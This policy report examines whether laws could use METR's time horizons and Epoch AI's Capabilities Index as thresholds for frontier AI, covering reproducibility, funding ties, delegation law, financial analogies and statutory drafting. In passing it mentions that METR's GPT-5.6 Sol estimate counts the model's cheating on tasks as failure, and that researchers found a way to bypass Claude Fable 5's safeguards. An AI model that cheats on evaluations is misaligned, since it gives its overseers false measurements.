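METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate "that we can stand behind". This policy is sensible for researchers, but it makes the publication date unpredictable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a published horizon on the day OpenAI released it, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not have one until about 11 weeks after its release.

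Epoch AI describes the ECI inconsistently across its website. *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, but the overview gives 41. The longer list is presumably current, because Epoch AI generates it from the settings that run the calculation. The page with the list also requires a model to have four benchmark scores, while the methodology requires four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with exactly four scores, one of them 0.95, would qualify only under the first rule. Such inconsistencies hardly matter on a research website, but a developer could go to court over them if the ECI decided its legal duties.

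Some of Epoch AI's choices are less visible. It found errors in 40% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, so it treats 60% as the highest possible score on that version. A score of 30% therefore counts as 50% in the calculation. If Epoch AI had put the error rate at 30%, the same score would have counted as 43%.

The ECI's benchmarks now include METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI takes directly from METR's analysis. They are one of 59 entries, so a revision by METR would probably have little effect on most ECI scores, but legislators could no longer treat the two measures as fully independent checks on each other.

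### What outsiders can check

Repeating the ECI calculation with Epoch AI's public code doesn't verify the scores that go into it. For many of the tests it runs, Epoch AI also publishes logs of each exchange with the model and how the answer was marked. It withholds the logs for MATH Level 5 because of copyright discussions, and for FrontierMath it shows only ten public questions. The scores on 14 of the 59 benchmarks come from developers' own reports, but these benchmarks are mostly older and easier, so they matter less for leading models.

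METR publishes its analysis code and data on individual runs, which let ErnestScribbler and Fithian refit the curves without METR's help. But METR keeps many of the tasks private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that produced the data. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, yet a developer challenging its score in court would want to see the tasks its model failed. Licensing boards deal with a similar conflict by keeping exam questions secret and letting a few officials review them. A regulator could do the same with METR's tasks.

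Keeping the tasks secret also depends on security. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Attackers would have much more reason to steal the tasks if the tasks determined which companies a law covered.

In January 2026, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK's AISI developed. METR tested five models on the original tasks with both, and the comparison gives some idea of what would happen if another institute ran METR's tasks.

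| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

All the differences fall well within METR's uncertainty intervals, and some come from chance variation between runs. The time horizons of three models that METR tested with both programs on the newer tasks changed by at most three minutes. Even so, a legal threshold of two and a half hours would have covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 when tested with one program and exempted it when tested with the other, although the same organization ran both tests.

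### Replications and variants

Other groups have reproduced the methods more often than the scores. AISI's cyber horizons show that a government institute can apply METR's approach to its own tasks, but they don't confirm METR's software horizons because they measure performance on cyber tasks.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the same idea to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, it estimates GPT-5.5's 50% horizon at about three minutes and finds that these horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's horizons for leading models are hours long and double every few months. Both results can be correct, but a statute that mentioned only "a 50% time horizon" could refer to either.

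The ECI is easier to rebuild. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the reanalysis that found four kinds of ability, first recreated Alexander Barry's one-dimensional Bayesian version. The four-dimensional version was less stable. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifted the projected dates for AI overtaking various groups of people by months or years.

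Anthropic calculates its own ECI and used it in its risk evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that evaluation, Anthropic combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and covers about 300 models. Few models and tests appear in both sets of data, so a score of 155 on Anthropic's index doesn't mean the same as 155 on the public one. A developer therefore could not use its internal score to show that its model was below a threshold set on the public index.

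Anthropic used its index to check whether progress had accelerated. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Progress accelerated in both cases, but the size of the acceleration depends heavily on which starting model the analyst chooses.

These examples support the published mathematics, but they give a regulator less reason to expect that an independent tester starting with only the model would get the same score. No outside group is known to have repeated METR's full set of tests.

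### Funding and ties to developers

METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, including its evaluations of new models. But developers give it free access to models and significant numbers of free tokens. METR could presumably buy some of the tokens itself, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

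That access can come with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The same condition applied to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. There is no sign that OpenAI changed either result, and METR disclosed the condition at the top of both reports. But a regulator shouldn't base a binding decision on a report that the regulated company can block.

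Epoch AI has closer financial ties to developers. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid or joint work with four of them:

- OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and, in 2026, an audit of its data and a tool for checking answers to open problems.
- Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations and a joint report, among other work.
- xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025.
- Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024.

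Google DeepMind funded the ECI paper and employed two of its five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah. OpenAI's support for FrontierMath caused more controversy, because Epoch AI disclosed it only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's results on the benchmark.

Epoch AI says that when it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Nothing suggests that these ties have changed an ECI score. But if the index became a legal trigger, Epoch AI would be scoring its own customers on a measure that could cost them money. A legislature could reasonably require it to give up the income from those customers first.

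Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that has provided about $48 million since 2022, or roughly 96% of the listed donations with stated amounts. Almost half of that came in a single grant in October 2026. This funding means Epoch AI doesn't have to depend on developers for money, but the index could lose its funding if Coefficient Giving's priorities changed.

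METR and Epoch AI are also connected. METR paid Epoch AI to build a software benchmark in 2025, and both have received money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the ECI paper, is now on METR's technical staff. These ties are normal in a small field, but they weaken any plan to have one organization audit the other.

### No access, no score

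METR's home page lists 15 evaluations of models or groups of models, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public. METR can also test a closed model after release through the developer's ordinary service, but if a legal duty applies before release, METR needs the developer's cooperation to test the model in time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older forum post, quotes METR as saying that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments. METR did not yet have these, and a statute could provide them.

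A government can also interrupt testing. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an export control directive led to a loss of access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the government had learned of a method, found by Amazon researchers, for bypassing the model's safeguards. Epoch AI reportedly halted its testing of Fable 5 that month, but no known statement from Epoch confirms this. Fable 5 had an ECI score by July.

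Even testers with access did not all measure the same thing. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains, Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests, and evaluators could count these as failures or send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index. Mythos 5 shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, so independent evaluators couldn't test it. A law that relied on public scores would have had no score for Mythos 5, which is probably the more concerning version.

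### Can American law give a private body this role?

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate its powers, and courts have been especially wary of delegation to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners agree on working hours that would bind the rest of the industry. METR and Epoch AI don't compete with the companies they would be scoring, so the conflict of interest is smaller than in *Carter*. But a law that relied on their scores would still face the objection that a private body was deciding who has legal duties.

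In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a system in which a federal agency uses a private nonprofit's forecasts. Each quarter, the nonprofit forecasts the needs of a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set telecommunications companies' payments into the fund. The Court found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the nonprofit only advised the agency, which kept the power to decide. The forecasts take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, so the agency's review doesn't have to be elaborate.

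By the same reasoning, a federal agency could probably use ECI scores as advice if Congress specified what kind of models to cover and the agency could reject a score. A law that automatically covered any model listed above 150 on Epoch AI's website would be much riskier. The FCC also has more control over its adviser than an agency would have over Epoch AI, because the FCC chair selects the nonprofit's board.

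Congress would need to authorize this clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies can update definitions faster than legislatures but can't override the statute. It also warns that recent court decisions make such updates harder. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If a statute said only "highly capable models", a court could decide for itself whether that phrase allowed an ECI threshold.

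### Adopting one edition or all future ones

Incorporation by reference lets a law adopt an outside document without reprinting it. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules, a federal regulation that does this adopts only the edition the agency names, not later revisions, and the document must be reasonably available to the people it affects. The ECI's formula and code could easily meet the availability requirement. It would be harder to meet with METR's private tasks, though an agency might adopt the published method and keep the tasks confidential.

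Federal limits on delegation don't bind the states, which have passed America's main frontier AI laws so far. State courts apply their own constitutions and don't always agree. Pennsylvania required doctors to rate injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the association could change the rating method whenever it liked. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming a particular edition. In 1996, New Mexico's Supreme Court had accepted a similar reference to later editions, partly because the association wrote the guide for purposes unrelated to the state's law.

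Epoch AI and METR also designed their measures for other purposes, which would help a law that uses them under New Mexico's reasoning. This would help less if either organization began revising its measure with the legal threshold in mind. Citing a dated edition is safer, especially since revisions have already moved some models across plausible thresholds.

The government needs to choose who applies the measure as well as which edition to use. A doctor can apply an old medical guide to a new patient without the association's help, but an old edition of the ECI contains no scores for new models. Someone has to test them, add the results and run the calculation. If only Epoch AI does this, it still decides which new models the law covers.

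### Credit ratings

For decades, American regulators used credit ratings from private agencies such as Moody's to decide, for example, which bonds banks could hold. The ratings assess how likely a borrower is to repay, and bond issuers usually paid for them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

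Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced some references with a requirement that banks judge for themselves whether a borrower could meet its commitments. This ended the formal dependence on ratings, but regulators lost a simple, uniform test. Removing a capability score from a law could be similarly awkward if no replacement were ready.

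The comparison with credit ratings is fairly strong for Epoch AI's paid work and much weaker for METR, which refuses payment from the companies it evaluates. Bond issuers wanted high ratings, while an AI developer near a legal threshold might want a low score. Outsiders can recalculate the ECI, whereas credit ratings relied more on private judgement. But defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, while a model wrongly scored below a threshold might never cause an incident that revealed the mistake.

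### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. Each day, selected banks submitted estimates, and lenders used the resulting rate in loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Some banks submitted false figures to benefit their own trades or to look financially stronger. Lending between banks had also shrunk, so even honest submissions often relied on judgement rather than actual loans.

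Many contracts had no workable plan for LIBOR's disappearance. Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in 2022 to give them a replacement based on a rate published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That rate tended to be lower than LIBOR, so the act added a fixed adjustment for each loan period. The main US dollar LIBOR rates ended in June 2023.

The ECI resembles LIBOR in that it uses some scores that developers submit, but it also draws on independent tests and doesn't need a new value every day. METR's shortage of tasks for the strongest models resembles the shrinking of the market that LIBOR measured. In both cases, the publisher can still produce a number when most of the evidence for it is gone.

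Replacing a capability score would be easier than replacing LIBOR in one respect, because a legislature could amend a single statute instead of fixing millions of private contracts. But converting the threshold to a new measure would be harder, because LIBOR and its replacement were both interest rates with years of daily data, while conversions between the ECI and time horizons are too imprecise for individual models.

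### Price indices and the case for a public institute

Laws can depend on a regularly revised measure when a public agency produces it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the consumer price indices that Congress uses to adjust Social Security benefits and federal tax brackets. The bureau updates the goods it tracks as consumer spending changes, much as Epoch AI updates its benchmarks. But the bureau works under laws that Congress wrote, publishes on announced dates and does not sell services to the people whose taxes depend on the result.

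A measure under public control can still come under pressure or be interrupted. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. The bureau published no consumer price index for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices.

Measuring inflation is also easier in some ways. The BLS collects tens of thousands of prices, and few sellers can noticeably move the index. A capability threshold applies to one model at a time, and the model's developer may control access to it. Familiar goods stay useful for measuring inflation, whereas benchmarks become saturated.

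A government institute could still fix several weaknesses of the private measures. A legislature could give it the power to demand access to models before their release, a duty to hear appeals and a budget that doesn't depend on donors. AISI already has much of the technical experience it would need, since it measures time horizons on cyber tasks itself and built the software that METR uses. Governments also work with the current publishers. AISI helps fund METR, and the European AI Office has hired both METR and Epoch AI as advisers.

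If a government took over the measurement completely, its testers might revise the tasks too slowly, and a government eager to promote its AI industry could press them to keep scores below the threshold. If METR and Epoch AI stopped publishing their own results, outsiders would find such interference harder to detect.

Certification would keep more of the benefits. The institute would approve a particular edition, verify the data and run its own tests on models near the threshold, while METR and Epoch AI continued to publish independently. This would be feasible now for the ECI, because its code is public. For the time horizon, METR would first have to share its private tasks with the institute. The institute would also need enough staff and computing power to challenge the publisher's results. Otherwise the private organization would still be making the decision.

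## How could a statute be drafted to use these measures?

Even a score that a public institute has certified can be wrong, because the choice of tasks, the harness and chance all affect it. Legislators can't eliminate these errors, but they can limit the damage by choosing what role the score plays in the statute. The table compares seven possible roles.

| Role of the score | If the score is too low | If the score is too high |
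|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | A capable model escapes every duty | A weaker model gets every duty |
| Alternative to a compute threshold | Compute may still bring the model in | A weaker model gets every duty |
| Extra condition on a compute threshold | A capable model escapes, however large | The law covers the model, as it would with compute alone |
| Rebuttable presumption | The presumption never arises | The developer has to disprove it |
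| One factor in a regulator's designation | Other evidence can outweigh it | Other evidence can outweigh it |
| First screen before hazard tests | A capable model skips the tests | A weaker model takes unnecessary tests |
| Signal to review a compute threshold | The review comes late | The regulator holds an unnecessary review |

A statute that uses a capability score as its only trigger is the easiest to understand, and it would cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But a single faulty test could then determine whether the law covers a model. The faulty DeepSeek-R1 result in Hobbhahn and colleagues' demonstration, for example, would have exempted that model.

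### Joining a score to a compute threshold

A law can join the two tests with "or", so that either one is enough, or with "and", so that a model has to meet both. Suppose each test alone misses 20% of the models the law should cover and wrongly covers 10% of the rest, and that the two tests err independently.

| Rule | Models missed | Models wrongly covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
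| Compute or score | 4% | 19% |
| Compute and score | 36% | 1% |

Real errors would overlap, which would make the differences smaller but not reverse them. "Or" also weakens the incentive to do badly on the test, because a developer whose model is above the compute threshold would be covered whatever the score, whereas under "and" a low score would exempt that developer.

A statute could cover only models that exceed both a compute threshold and a capability score. The argument for requiring both is that compute thresholds will soon cover many ordinary models, and a score condition would automatically exempt the weaker ones. This design is more attractive when the duties are expensive to meet.

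### Leaving room for judgement

A rebuttable presumption based on a high score puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best, but the statute has to define what would rebut it. Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the EU's presumption as one that developers can rebut by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also pose systemic risk in fact, because otherwise the EU's rules would cover an advanced model with near-perfect guardrails. If developers can rely on guardrails, a high score doesn't settle whether the rules apply, and large companies can afford to contest the presumption more easily than small ones.

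The EU also lets the Commission designate models individually, because a presumption misses dangerous models that score too low. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. It argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, because a model needs to meet only one of Article 51's conditions. Designation could therefore cover specialized models that have no general score.

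Designation makes a law less predictable, since a developer doesn't know its status until the regulator decides. California's legislators considered a more restrained version. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an abandoned clause in SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The law could not have covered those developers until the legislature passed another act. CSIS calls this slower but more democratic than the EU's procedure.

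### Using scores to adjust a compute threshold

The most cautious design keeps compute as the trigger and uses capability scores to decide when to change the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this for an international system that could pause AI development. It argues that evaluations should not trigger a pause themselves, because they can miss unknown dangers, but can help set the threshold. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the threshold should likewise change with technology, and benchmarks should supplement it.

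A regulator could choose a reference score, check each year how little compute a model needed to reach it, and lower the compute threshold in proportion. If that amount halves every nine months, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to about 4 × 10^25 after one year and 1.6 × 10^25 after two. At the sixfold annual decline that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 and then 2.8 × 10^24. The regulator could use the scores of actual models to see which estimate was closer.

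An error in a score could bring the review forward or delay it, but would not by itself give any developer new duties. The drawback is that efficient models can still fall outside the statute between reviews.

### Should the line move with the frontier?

An absolute threshold stays at the same level of capability, while a relative threshold rises as the best models improve. Brundage and colleagues use a relative threshold to define frontier AI for auditing. Their definition covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of capability benchmarks.

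On the ECI, this rule would cover every model that matches the best score from a year earlier. In August 2026 that score was GPT-5's 150, so a relative threshold and an absolute threshold of 150 would have covered the same models, including the roughly 40 that had caught up with GPT-5. After that, the relative threshold would rise above 150 as the best score from a year earlier increased.

| Date | Absolute line | Relative line |
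|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 150 | 150 |
| February 2027 | 150 | at least 155 |
| September 2027 | 150 | about 167 |

(The later relative lines come from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.)

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable. It is also less sensitive to revisions of the index, because the regulator compares two models on the same edition, and a change that raises both scores equally has no effect. But the law would stop covering GPT-5 by February 2027, even though the model would be as useful to an attacker as before. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether the law would apply to them, since the threshold would depend on their competitors' releases.

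Faster progress also puts the relative line further below the best model. The line is 14 points below at a pace of 14 points a year and 28 points below at 28 points a year, so a model 20 points behind the best would be exempt in the first case and covered in the second.

The wording of a definition affects how many systems it would cover if progress slowed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown could leave very few in scope. They compare their definition with the one used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which requires a model to outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best score didn't rise for a year, no new model could meet that test. A rule covering models "no more than a year behind" would still include every model that matched the best, and their number would grow as competitors caught up.

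The statute would also have to say whether unreleased models count toward the state of the art. If they did, a company's unreleased model could raise the threshold without its competitors knowing. It would be fairer to calculate the threshold from released models and apply it to unreleased ones as well.

Legislators could use a relative threshold for some duties and an absolute threshold for others. Brundage and colleagues focus on the frontier partly because the newest systems are the least understood, and that reason supports a relative threshold for duties such as audits and transparency reports. An absolute threshold suits protections against a particular hazard, because the hazard doesn't shrink when a better model appears. To cover specialized systems, Brundage and colleagues also suggest setting one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks. A system would be covered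 if it met any one of them.

### Applying a 12-hour line

Suppose a law covers models with a 50% time horizon of at least 12 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it counted cheating as failure, it put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. The 12-hour threshold falls inside both intervals, so whether the law covers each model depends on whether it uses the estimate or one end of the interval.

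| Figure that must reach 12 hours | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Covered | Exempt |
| Lower end of the interval | Exempt | Exempt |
| Upper end of the interval | Covered | Covered |

If the law uses the lower end of the interval, the public bears the risk of error, because a model is exempt unless the regulator is nearly certain that it meets the threshold. The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is about half its central estimate. A model with a similar interval would need an estimate of around 23 hours to be covered, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. The rule would therefore cover almost no models until METR had more long tasks. It would also reward developers for making their models hard to test, since poorer data widens the interval.

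If the law uses the upper end of the interval, developers bear the risk. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon on version 1.1 was only 5 hours 20 minutes, but its interval reached 12 hours 9 minutes (before the March 2026 correction), so the law would have covered it. The advantage is that developers would have a reason to help testers narrow the interval.

Using the central estimate divides the risk more evenly but treats Sol's 11.3 hours as clearly different from 12. A law could instead use the probability that a model is above the line. The rough figures below assume that the logarithm of the true horizon follows a bell curve as wide as METR's interval.

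| Centre of the curve | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 73% | 45% |
| Middle of the interval (on a logarithmic scale) | 89% | 62% |

A "more likely than not" standard would cover Mythos Preview either way, but whether it would cover Sol depends on a statistical choice that few legislators would think to specify.

The required probability should depend on the cost of each mistake. A regulator minimizes the expected cost by covering a model when:

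probability above the line > cost of wrongly covering / (cost of wrongly covering + cost of missing)

If missing a capable model is four times as bad as wrongly covering a weaker one, the required probability is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, and the law would cover both Sol and Mythos Preview. If wrongly covering a model is four times as bad as missing one, the required probability is 80%. Sol would then be exempt, and Mythos Preview could fall on either side. A duty to notify the regulator could reasonably use the lower figure, and a burdensome restriction on release the higher one. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so the ratio would be a political choice.

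A statute could also impose only light duties and require more tests while the legal threshold falls inside the interval. But repeating the same tests would not narrow these intervals much, because they are wide mainly due to a shortage of long tasks.

### Clauses the statute would need

Whatever role the score has, the statute should settle six matters in advance. For a time-horizon threshold, the clauses might read as follows.

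| Matter | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Version | "Time horizon" means the 50% horizon under Time Horizon 1.1, including the correction of March 3, 2026. |
| Test conditions | The tester shall use the harness, token budget and rule on cheating in the schedule to this act. |
| Who measures | The institute shall test each model within 30 days of receiving access to it. |
| Models already classified | A new version of the measure does not change a model's classification. |
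| Missing scores | If the institute has not published a valid score, the compute threshold applies. |
| Review | The agency shall review the version and the threshold every year, and sooner if the measure can no longer separate leading models. |

The date in the version clause matters because the correction moved Claude Opus 4.6 to one minute below 12 hours. A statute doesn't have to contain all this detail. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that Congress often writes a general definition and lets an agency issue a more technical one that it can update. Before adopting a new version, the agency should publish scores for the same models on both versions so it can convert the threshold.

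Compute thresholds also raise the problem of who should do the measuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the compute rules in the three jurisdictions it examines rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A public institute would need money and legal authority to provide that check. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI statutory authorization and funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

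The clause on existing classifications would have kept Claude Opus 4.6 covered after METR's correction. But it would also preserve mistaken classifications, so developers need a way to get a model exempted. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of deployment, or one that has fallen out of use. The statute would have to specify whether exemptions are temporary or permanent, and whether the developer, a third party or the regulator decides on them.

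A statute could fall back on a compute threshold when a model has no score. If a missing score meant exemption, developers would benefit from refusing evaluators access to their models. The fallback would also keep the law workable if METR stopped publishing. Existing classifications would stand until the agency adopted a replacement measure.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend that reviews follow a predictable schedule, with advance notice, public input and enough staff to act sooner when necessary. They also recommend a purpose clause that limits what the agency can change. For example, the clause could require that an updated threshold cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. Without such a clause, an agency wouldn't know whether to raise the threshold as models improve or keep it where a hazard begins.

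### Asking CAISI to write the definition

Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. The best argument for this plan is that compute thresholds can put equally capable models under different rules, for example when a developer makes a small model from a large one through distillation or pruning (removing parts of the network).

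In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also favours a changeable, capability-based definition and federal designations made in coordination with CAISI. Sexton argues that only the federal government can guarantee a single standard across state borders. The memo lists seven frontier models, each from a different company, but gives no score that separates them from other models, so CAISI would have to supply one.

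The main objection is that Congress would be passing a law before anyone knew what it covered. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes a similar plan because even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and CAISI would develop those methods with the companies it was measuring. The paper cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

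The ECI and the time horizon already exist, so CAISI could use one of them while it developed something better. But neither directly measures the capabilities that Maldonado has in mind, and a temporary definition could last for years. With a compute threshold that applied until CAISI finished, developers would at least know whether the statute covered them.

### Regulating developers instead of models

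*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes thresholds for developers instead of models. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, so the duties can apply from the start.

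They argue that many risks don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a powerful agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that can supply it, and the combination could be more dangerous than either alone. Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report major new capabilities at regular intervals.

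Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous properties triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. This objection is weaker for general scores, because companies want them for marketing, but a developer near a threshold might still avoid thorough testing.

Companies could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

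A dangerous model from a small developer is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, because the distinctive problems of advanced models come from the models rather than their creators, who vary considerably. Michigan's H.B. 4668 tries to address both concerns. According to CSIS, it covers developers that have spent over $5 million on computation for the model and over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure may be set low to cover DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million.

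Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design, in which one sufficiently large model brings the whole developer under the law. A capability score could replace the measure of size. Once one of a company's models scored above the threshold, the company's duties would also cover its next training run, before the new model had a score. This would solve much of the timing problem for established developers, but a newcomer would remain exempt until someone had tested its first powerful model.

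### Bills before Congress

Several federal proposals combine a threshold for models with one for developers. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same 10^26-operation threshold as the state laws and adds a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which two representatives proposed on July 23, 2026, varies developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

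Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. It builds on a framework from June that applies to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These financial conditions would exempt small companies, even one with a very capable model.

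Other proposals focus on hazards. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A hazard-based standard is closer to the law's purpose than a general score, but it depends on tests that are still immature.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would require the National Security Agency to review covered models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that each review could take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from delays, but models would be released unreviewed if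 the agency had too few staff. A general capability score could help the agency decide which models to review first.

None of these proposals is known to use the time horizon or the ECI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
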